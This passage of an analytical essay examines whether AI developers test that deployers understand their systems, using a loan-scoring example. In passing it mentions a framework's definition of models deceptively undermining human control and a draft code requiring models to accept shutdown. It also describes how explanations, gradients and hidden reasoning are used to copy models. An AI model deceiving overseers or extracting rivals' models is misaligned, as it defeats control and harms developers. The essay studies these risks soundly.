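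Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a web summary, adds that the company trained nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers in responsible AI. All these figures show that Microsoft has a large and active programme, but not how often users failed a test of intelligibility or what the teams did about it. To show that, Microsoft would have to publish how many systems missed a criterion under A5 or T1, and how many of those it released anyway.

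Some of its case studies show more clearly what teams do. One covers Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails, books meetings and does other office tasks. Before release, the team tested whether the agent avoided harmful output, resisted malicious instructions and kept to its task. One of the main safeguards is that the user has to approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the original instructions already gave permission.

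That safeguard works only if users notice when a proposed email is wrong. The evaluations in the case study all concern the agent's behaviour, and none measures how many bad emails users catch. A team could easily measure this by planting ten mistakes among a hundred proposed actions and counting how many of the mistakes users approve. There is some reason to worry that users would miss them, since Microsoft mentions research in the same report in which people who used AI to complete a task felt they had thought less critically.

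Microsoft's evaluation of Copilot Health, which answers questions about users' symptoms and medical records, came closer to a test on people. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, together with members of the public, assessed its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The team also did research with users from different socio-economic backgrounds. That research affected the release in May 2026, which Microsoft initially limited to selected US adults chosen to match the people studied. But users can find an answer clear and still misinterpret it, for example when it gives advice about chest pain.

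In a third example, release does depend on test results. Microsoft's marketing staff use an agent on the company's websites that answers customers' questions about products and prices. The teams behind it test whether its answers are safe and stick to the source material, and they "halt deployment if quality bars are not met". The tests are automated, so they can be run without recruiting anyone.

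Outside checks add a little assurance. Several Microsoft products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, are certified under ISO 42001, but these certificates, like IBM's, cover the company's procedures rather than the products themselves.

### Rules for how models behave

Other developers' best-known commitments instead describe how a model should act. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude, among many other things, to be honest about itself and its reasoning and to keep its work legible to people. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, which includes expressing uncertainty when it matters.

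These rules could help an overseer a great deal. An agent that followed them might have told the loan officer that it had matched the courier's firm only by name, though she would still have had to realise that a shared name is weak evidence.

The Anthropic and OpenAI documents both distinguish the businesses that build on a model from the people who use it, which partly identifies the deployer. Neither makes release depend on testing what those users understand. This omission is weaker evidence against the companies than it would be in rules for product teams, because a document about a model's conduct would not normally include tests of users such as bank staff.

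In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Microsoft AI announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes the draft as a sign of growing concern in the industry about keeping future AI under human control. THE Journal reported that month that the draft would require models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

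These rules would let a loan officer stop an agent at any moment, but that power doesn't help her until she suspects a mistake.

### Conditions of release for dangerous models

For some risks, developers do accept conditions on releasing a model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft tracks whether its most advanced models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out highly destructive cyberattacks. It also tracks advanced autonomy, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In the first version (2025), Microsoft committed to pause developing and deploying a model if it couldn't sufficiently reduce such a risk. Microsoft reports that the 2026 update didn't change its operational policy.

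Loss of control comes closest to the overseer's problem. Microsoft defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The loan-scoring network does none of this. It only returns 31%, and the bank can switch it off at any time, but its staff may not know when they should.

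Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks of the same general type, which also concentrate on severe harms. Reserving the strictest conditions for the worst outcomes is reasonable, because a model that helps someone make a weapon could kill thousands of people, while a courier whose credit score is misread loses her van. But the frameworks show that these companies can write a commitment in the form "if the test gives this result, we don't release".

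Commitments about written reasoning serve overseers more directly. Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so that the text stays useful for finding misbehaviour. This mainly helps the developer's own staff and the software that monitors the model. A bank using the model may also benefit if it can see the reasoning. The practice preserves evidence that could help someone understand a decision, but it does not specify who should be able to use that evidence or how much they should be able to learn from it.

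IBM is the clearest case of strong transparency without a test of intelligibility. De Laat recorded in 2021 that its principles included both transparency and explainability, and IBM scored far above every other developer in the 2025 transparency index. Under these principles, companies should be clear about who trains an AI system, what data they used and what went into its recommendations. This commitment is more specific than most because it lists the information to disclose. A validator would find that information useful, but she would still have to find out for herself whether the loan officers can use it.

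### The results

The table applies the four questions to these commitments. In the last column, only a condition that concerns people's understanding counts.

| Commitment | Names the deployer or overseer | Specifies what they must understand | Tests this on people | Release depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2022 Standard, goal A5 | yes, overseers | yes | yes, if Microsoft controls the oversight | no, a missed criterion leads to a plan |
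| Same, goal T1 | yes, and affected people | yes | yes | no, a missed criterion leads to a plan |
| Same, goal T2 | yes, people who choose or build on a system | yes | no | no |
| Deployer Chapter, as Microsoft describes it | yes, users and overseers | in general terms | none described | none described |
| Anthropic's constitution | partly | in general terms | no | no |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | partly | in general terms | no | no |
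| Microsoft's framework for advanced models | no | no | no | no |
| Google's practice on written reasoning | no | no | no | no |
| IBM's principles | no | partly | no | no |

None of these commitments gets four yeses, and only two, both goals from a single company, get three. This supports the claim that developers seldom make intelligibility a condition of release, at least in public, but not the stronger claim that they ignore the subject. Microsoft wrote a test on users into its routine product development process in 2022, more than five years before the EU's rules on oversight of credit scoring are due to apply.

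The evidence has two gaps. Developers may run tests that they never publish, and a company that builds medical or credit software may run far more of them than one that builds a general chatbot. The documents also come from very large companies. The courier's bank bought its scoring model from a smaller specialist, which might publish no principles but still spend a week with every new customer's loan officers. A bank can find this out only by asking the supplier, and the four questions would work as well in a sales meeting as they do on a published document.

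Microsoft's rules would need only a small change to get the fourth yes. When a system misses a criterion under A5 or T1, the team now writes a plan. The rule could instead forbid release until the system passes, unless the Office of Responsible AI approves an exception with an end date and the team tells customers what users got wrong. Teams could still, for a good reason, release a product that people partly misunderstand, but the bank would know about the problem before its officers started using the scores.

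## Why developers seldom make intelligibility a requirement

Microsoft could require systems to pass a test before release by rewriting a paragraph of its rules, and other developers could copy that paragraph. Six reasons might explain why they haven't. Developers have stated some of them, and others are inferences from developers' behavior.

| Possible reason | Have developers said so? |
|---|---|
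| They don't know who will use a general model, or for what | Yes |
| Nobody has agreed on a measure of understanding | Yes, about a universal measure |
| Explanations can help rivals copy a model | Yes, about written reasoning |
| A promise that users will understand creates liability | No, this is an inference |
| Buyers seldom ask for it | Partly, in interviews with researchers |
| Testing a model's behaviour protects people better | Partly; they describe the tests but don't make the comparison |

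A good reason should also fit banks and public bodies, since some of them ask for more understanding than developers do.

### Not knowing who will use the model

A loan-scoring company knows that loan officers will read its scores, but the developer of a general language model may not know that a software company has put the model into a lending product. Whether someone understands a system depends on who they are and what they have to do, so the developer can't tell whom to test or on what. It leaves the testing to the software company, which can leave it to the bank.

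Microsoft (2020) gave a version of this reason in its comments on NIST's draft report about explainable AI. It said that the need for intelligibility can arise in an "almost limitless range of scenarios", and that making a system intelligible starts with asking who the people around it are, what they want to know and why. This is good advice for the loan-scoring company, but it also gives the developer of a general model a reason to wait until a customer has answered those questions.

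Developers can't test every use of a model. Suppose a language model has customers in 50 industries, with four tasks in each industry and three kinds of overseer for each task. Testing all 600 combinations with 20 people each would take 12,000 testers before every release. But the developer could test only the ten combinations where a misunderstanding would do the most harm, which would take 200 people. Microsoft had more clinicians than that assess Copilot Health. Developers already test chatbots on a sample of questions, since they can't predict what people will ask.

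The duty can also fall to someone who can't carry it out. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives. One expert described reviewing a system that combined internal tools with other companies' components, which nobody really understood and the client called a black box. In the courier's case, the bank knows its officers, but only the developer can redesign the screen, and the developer has never met an officer.

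This reason fits banks well. A bank knows its officers, its customers and its 20% limit, so it can work out what an officer needs to understand. The reason also fits the exception in Microsoft's Standard for products whose oversight Microsoft doesn't control. But it doesn't excuse the loan-scoring company, because its product has only one use.

### The lack of an agreed measure

A release criterion needs a measure and a pass mark, and a manager who wants to delay a launch needs colleagues to accept both. Agreement is hard to get when the criterion is how well users understand a model, because an officer may predict the model's scores well and still miss its errors. A product team with a bad result could always argue that the researchers had used the wrong test.

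Microsoft told NIST that situations and people vary so much that "universal metrics for evaluation are impractical". Practitioners also report trouble with measurement. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, based on 24 interviews, says companies tend to act only under outside pressure, partly because they lack metrics. For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who worked on responsible AI in Swiss organisations or advised them. Technical staff in particular worried about how to measure whether an AI project was trustworthy.

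Most of these people were talking about responsible AI in general, including fairness and privacy. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) focuses on explainability and draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explanations for language-processing software. Judging the quality of an explanation was one of the practitioners' main difficulties, and the interviewees didn't agree on what "explainability" meant.

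However, Microsoft accepted in its comments to NIST that metrics can work in a narrow context, and a release criterion for one product applies in a very narrow context. The forty-application test, for example, is only for loan officers who use one model. Two years after sending these comments, Microsoft told its own teams to define metrics and release criteria for intelligibility for each product.

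Without a shared measure, developers' results can't be compared. If officers catch 80% of the errors in one developer's test and 60% in another's, the second developer may have used harder files. A developer that does well therefore gains little by publishing the result. Some customers still want a single figure. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an organisation working on healthcare that developed an explainability score for comparing models because its clients wanted one. But a model's score can't show whether a particular bank's officers understand that model.

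Banks have no agreed measure of intelligibility either, but supervisors still expect validators to understand what they validate. The American guidance describes "effective challenge" without setting a threshold for it. The lack of a measure is therefore a poor explanation of why banks and developers differ.

### Copying a model through its explanations

A developer may fear that a customer or competitor will use explanations of a model to rebuild it. The risk depends on the kind of model and the kind of explanation, and some models contain little that is secret.

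Take a logistic regression with twenty facts. A customer who receives the exact probability *p* can turn it back into the weighted sum that produced it:

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₀x₂₀*

The customer knows the facts, so only the 21 numbers *b₀* to *b₂₀* are unknown. The scores of 21 suitably different applications give 21 equations, which are enough to work out the whole formula without any explanation. An explanation makes this faster. With a gradient, which measures how strongly the score reacts to each fact, the customer can recover all twenty weights from one application and then use its score to find the constant.

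Neural networks are harder to copy, but some explanations make it much easier. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one of the earliest, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli and colleagues copied a network that recognises handwritten digits. Their copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 queries when the network returned only its answers. Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals, and after 1,000 queries their copy of a model agreed with the original about 93% of the time. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that the best possible counterfactuals also allow efficient copying of decision trees. It gives refused credit as an example of a decision where such explanations benefit people, so lenders face a conflict between explaining their decisions and protecting their models.

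The feature attributions on a loan officer's screen seem to reveal much less. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a published attack that uses SHAP and LIME. Across six datasets and five types of model, an attacker who knew which facts mattered most had no systematic advantage over one who guessed which facts to vary.

One part of LIME's output did help the attacker, by up to 41 percentage points. LIME sorts a number such as a card balance into ranges, and the attacker used the boundaries between the ranges to choose which values to try next. But by default those boundaries come from the background data, and an attacker with similar data can calculate them without LIME's output. Magara and colleagues built an attack that used no explanations, and it did 7 points better than the published attack that used them. They tested only fairly simple models of tabular data, so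 their result may not hold for neural networks.

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, and that the risk of giving one should be judged against what the same attacker could do without it. By that standard, the loan-scoring company has a reasonable case against giving out gradients or unlimited exact counterfactuals, but a weak case against showing officers the main reasons for a score they already see. An applicant like the courier receives one explanation of one decision, which is very little information for copying the model.

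### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Developers of language models worry more about revealing written reasoning, because a rival can collect the text a model writes while it works and use it to train another model. This is called distillation.

OpenAI gave this reason openly when it introduced its o1 models in 2024. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's statement that it decided not to show the raw reasoning after weighing user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI also didn't want users to see reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies. Willison, a software developer who builds on such models, was unhappy with the decision.

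Google at first showed Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning in AI Studio, its tool for developers, and VentureBeat listed this clarity first among four reasons for businesses to take the model seriously. In May 2025 Google replaced the raw text with summaries. It presented the summaries to business customers as an improvement in clarity and auditability (Mitchell, 2025, *Google unveils Gemini 2.5 updates for enhanced AI on Vertex*).

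Many developers who built products on the model disagreed. VentureBeat reported that they had used the reasoning to find out why an answer was wrong and to tune agents, and that one of them now had to guess. In *Massive Regression*, a long thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the summaries were "often just plain wrong" because the smaller model that wrote them misread the original reasoning. This matters to a bank's validator because an inaccurate summary can mislead her even when the reasoning was faithful.

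Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression* that very few users of the Gemini app read the reasoning, so summaries made the app better for them. He accepted that developers had good uses for the raw text. He added that Google had removed the raw text months earlier from the interface that other companies' software uses, so summaries were a step forward there. He could imagine raw reasoning becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" in the long run. Google staff later acknowledged the criticism and promised developers early notice of changes.

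Kilpatrick's reasons concerned the product and its users. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that hiding the reasoning also makes a model harder for competitors to copy. Google probably had this commercial motive too, but that is an inference, whereas OpenAI stated it.

Anthropic's customers never see the raw reasoning. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, explains that they can get a summary written by a different model. By default, the newest Claude models return an empty field instead of a summary, and customers pay for the full reasoning either way. Anthropic says the purpose of the summaries is "preventing misuse", and that leaving them out makes answers start sooner. If the bank's agent runs on one of these models, the loan officer can't read even a summary of its reasoning until the supplier switches summaries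 on.

By late 2026 the developers had evidence that copying was a real risk. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, begun in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods have cut the data such campaigns harvest by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic also presents these methods as a safety measure, because a company that copies a model's abilities may not build equally good safeguards.

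In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gave the same kind of reason, with an emphasis on hacking skills. O'Shei (2026) summarises its results in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Models that OpenAI trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, so summaries do give some protection against distillation. In an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

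Hiding the reasoning text only partly protects a model. *RECAST* (2026) and *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) both deal with reconstructing usable reasoning from a model's visible answers. O'Shei also objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what an agent did, since the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears there.

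How much an overseer loses depends on the job. Kambhampati said that most users can't understand raw reasoning, and that DeepSeek's R1 wrote 30 pages to solve a simple planning problem. A loan officer with ten minutes would not read 30 pages about the courier, but the validator might if she were investigating why the agent had picked the wrong firm.

The fear of copying is the best-documented reason, but it mostly explains why developers withhold information and reasons, not why they don't test understanding. In a test where officers review forty old applications, the developer learns how they use the score, and the officers see nothing they wouldn't see at work. A company could keep every parameter and every line of reasoning secret and still refuse to release a product until officers could tell when to overrule it. The fear of copying is a stronger reason against transparency than against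 intelligibility, yet developers readily endorse transparency.

Banks have less to fear than developers from having their models copied, because they earn money from loans rather than from models. The law also requires banks to give some reasons for their decisions, and in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a trade secret is not an automatic excuse for withholding them. This may be part of why banks explain more to applicants than developers do to banks.

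### Liability for a promise

If the loan-scoring company advertises that trained officers catch eight of the model's ten worst errors, a bank whose officers catch five may want its money back. A failed test could be even worse for the company if it sold the product anyway, because the result would be written proof that it knew officers misread the scores. The company can avoid creating that proof by never running the test.

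No developer has cited liability in the statements on reasoning and intelligibility, where the companies give other motives. The nearest evidence is in the transparency index, which suggests that developers publish few risk tests because they fear lawsuits, but this is also an inference. If developers do worry about liability, some may test users and keep the results private, and outsiders could not tell them from companies that never tested anyone.

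Legal concerns can also give developers a reason to make their systems intelligible. Microsoft told NIST that intelligibility can help a company show that it complies with the law. In its example, a lending system unintentionally uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, and people might detect this by examining how the training data influences the recommendations. A developer that never checked whether officers could use its product might also look careless in court, though that would depend on the country and the contract.

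Some companies have done more because they worried about the consequences. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a European insurer whose risk team modelled the lost clients, brand damage and other effects that would follow if the press exposed bias in one of its algorithms. Managers then took the subject more seriously.

If liability is a motive, it would explain a difference between banks and developers. A bank has to answer for its refusals whatever it promised, so evidence that its officers understand the model mostly helps it. For a developer, the same evidence amounts to a promise it could have avoided making.

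### What buyers ask for

Companies build what customers pay for. If a bank compares scoring models by accuracy and price, a developer that spends a month testing whether loan officers understand its model will launch later and charge more than its competitors. Few buyers will notice any improvement in intelligibility.

Bhatt and colleagues studied who uses explanations by interviewing about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Roughly twenty were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools, and the other thirty described how their organisations used them. The most common audience was the organisation's own machine learning engineers, who wanted to find faults before launch, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The people affected by a decision rarely saw an explanation.

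Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers and three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. In those three, the organisation judged its explanations by "completeness", meaning that the shares add up to the model's output. The Shapley values for the two-fact applicant are complete, but they still led the officer to expect the wrong score. In none of the eight uses did an organisation judge its explanations by whether people made better decisions.

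One organisation in the study helped financial institutions explain their credit models. Risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before launch to check that the model relied on sensible facts. But the organisation generated explanations of individual outputs only after loan officers and other decision-makers had decided whether to overrule them, which was too late to help with that decision.

Interviewees also described practical obstacles. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the method was slow and kept picking out the same few unusual drivers, who influenced everyone's premium. Some managers promoted explanations because their company had AI principles, and explaining decisions sometimes became a formality.

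Those interviews are seven years old, but newer studies suggest that the tools still disappoint people. Dhaini and colleagues found that 11 of their 15 interviewees (73%) had low satisfaction with the methods they used and that interviewees mainly wanted faithful, simple explanations. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) reports two surveys. In the first, participants wanted explanations for all 14 systems they were shown, and people with a computer science background wanted them for AI about as much as everyone else. In the second, less experienced developers ranged from uncertain to sceptical about whether LIME or SHAP would help them find problems in systems they were building.

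People do want explanations, and low demand may partly reflect how little the available products help. Buyers can complain loudly, as Google's customers did, but those customers were software developers who asked for the raw text so they could debug their own products. A bank that wants its officers to catch errors would have to ask for something else, such as the results of a test, and it may not think to ask if it has never seen such a test.

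This reason largely explains why banks behave differently. Bhatt and colleagues found that financial organisations audited every model internally because regulation required it. The demand came from the banks' supervisors, and it was for risk and legal teams to understand the models. Most other buyers have no supervisor making such a demand. Even under Canada's stricter guideline, banks mainly ask vendors for documents, not for tests of whether officers understand a model.

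### Testing the model instead of the person

Developers may also think that testing and correcting the model protects people better than teaching anyone to understand it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes the company's approach as several layers of defence, including safety training, tests of behaviour, review of code by agents, and monitoring of the model's reasoning. None of these layers requires a customer's staff to understand the model. OpenAI doesn't claim that the layers make such understanding unnecessary. That is an inference from where the company puts its effort.

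There are good reasons for this view. Suppose tests reveal a fault in the scoring model, and the developer's repair cuts errors from 100 to 80 per 1,000 applications. An officer reached the same total earlier, but had to overrule 60 decisions, 40 of them correctly, to do so. The repair works at every bank that installs the new version, even when officers are tired or new to the job. Experiments also give developers little reason to expect explanations would have done as well.

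But the developer tests the model on its own data, which may contain few seasonal businesses or self-employed couriers. After the repair, 80 applicants in every 1,000 still get the wrong decision, and the bank's officers are the people who might notice. A developer that believes human checking adds nothing should tell its customers, who are paying officers to do it. The forty-application test is also a test of behaviour. It measures how the model and the officer perform together, which determines whether the courier gets her loan.

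OpenAI also relies on reading its models' reasoning but withholds the raw text from customers. Both policies may be justified, but together they let the developer's staff see what a model is doing much better than the bank's staff can.

Banks also test how their models behave, but their supervisors want validators to examine a model's design too. A belief in testing therefore doesn't explain why developers ask for less understanding than banks do.

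### Principles without practice

Two studies of companies' motives help explain why developers adopt principles at all, which none of the six reasons does. Both studies cover responsible AI as a whole rather than intelligibility.

In *Doing versus Saying*, Bughin (2024) examined large firms around the world and found that only a small minority had put responsible AI into practice extensively. Social pressure was associated more with designing policies, which Bughin calls "saying", than with carrying them out, while competitive pressure was associated more with carrying them out. Firms with better data, systems and staff for AI had also done more to practise responsible AI, so some of the others may have been unable rather than unwilling to do more.

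Publishing a principle of transparency is an effective way for a company to answer social pressure, because critics and journalists can easily check that the principle exists. They can't easily check whether loan officers understand the company's product, so the same pressure may never lead the company to test this.

A second audience for published AI principles is the people a company wants to hire. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, looked for such principles at more than 8,700 firms that develop AI and collected 125 sets from 2018 to 2022. They combined these with job advertisements, patents and scientific papers. They argue that firms adopt principles to attract AI scientists, who are scarce and many of whom care about responsible AI.

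A one-unit increase in a firm's advertisements for AI research jobs was associated with 22% higher odds of having principles. About 1.4% of the firms had any, so this would raise a typical firm's chance to only about 1.7%. The association came mainly from firms seeking deep learning specialists, who were the hardest to find. Closer collaboration with university researchers was associated with 28% higher odds.

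The best evidence for the argument is that Ahmed and Jia found a link between adopting principles and doing research, but no link with holding AI patents. If firms adopted principles simply because they worked with AI and saw the risks, those with many AI patents should have adopted them too. The scientists who campaign for responsible AI tend to work in research. These findings are correlations, though, and a firm that takes ethics seriously might also do more research.

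The 125 sets of principles were very similar, as one would expect if companies wrote them for the same readers. A scientist choosing between two employers can read both companies' principles in a few minutes. She is unlikely to ask how many bad loans an officer caught, and the companies have little reason to tell her.

According to Ahmed and Jia, firms are reluctant to carry out principles they have published, partly because doing so requires specialist staff, slows launches and leaves them less free to choose profitable work. As an example of a delay, they cite Google, which held back its own chatbot over ethical concerns and lost the early lead to ChatGPT. In the Swiss interviews, lack of money was the most frequent obstacle. Viganò and colleagues found that companies often had no budget for responsible AI, and that many preferred to wait and see what others did and what the law would require.

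Company staff describe the same incentives. An adviser told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that companies base their principles on what they already do, so the principles require little change. Another practitioner said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." The article nevertheless concludes that the main barrier is turning abstract principles into daily work, more than a lack of commitment. These interviews cover small samples of people who chose to talk about the subject, many of whom work for companies that use AI rather than develop it.

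Bughin's result on competition suggests that developers might make intelligibility a requirement if it helped them win contracts. A city, for example, could award points to bidders whose products help its officers make better decisions. The loan-scoring company would then have to test whether officers can use its scores before bidding, or risk finding out in front of the customer that they can't.
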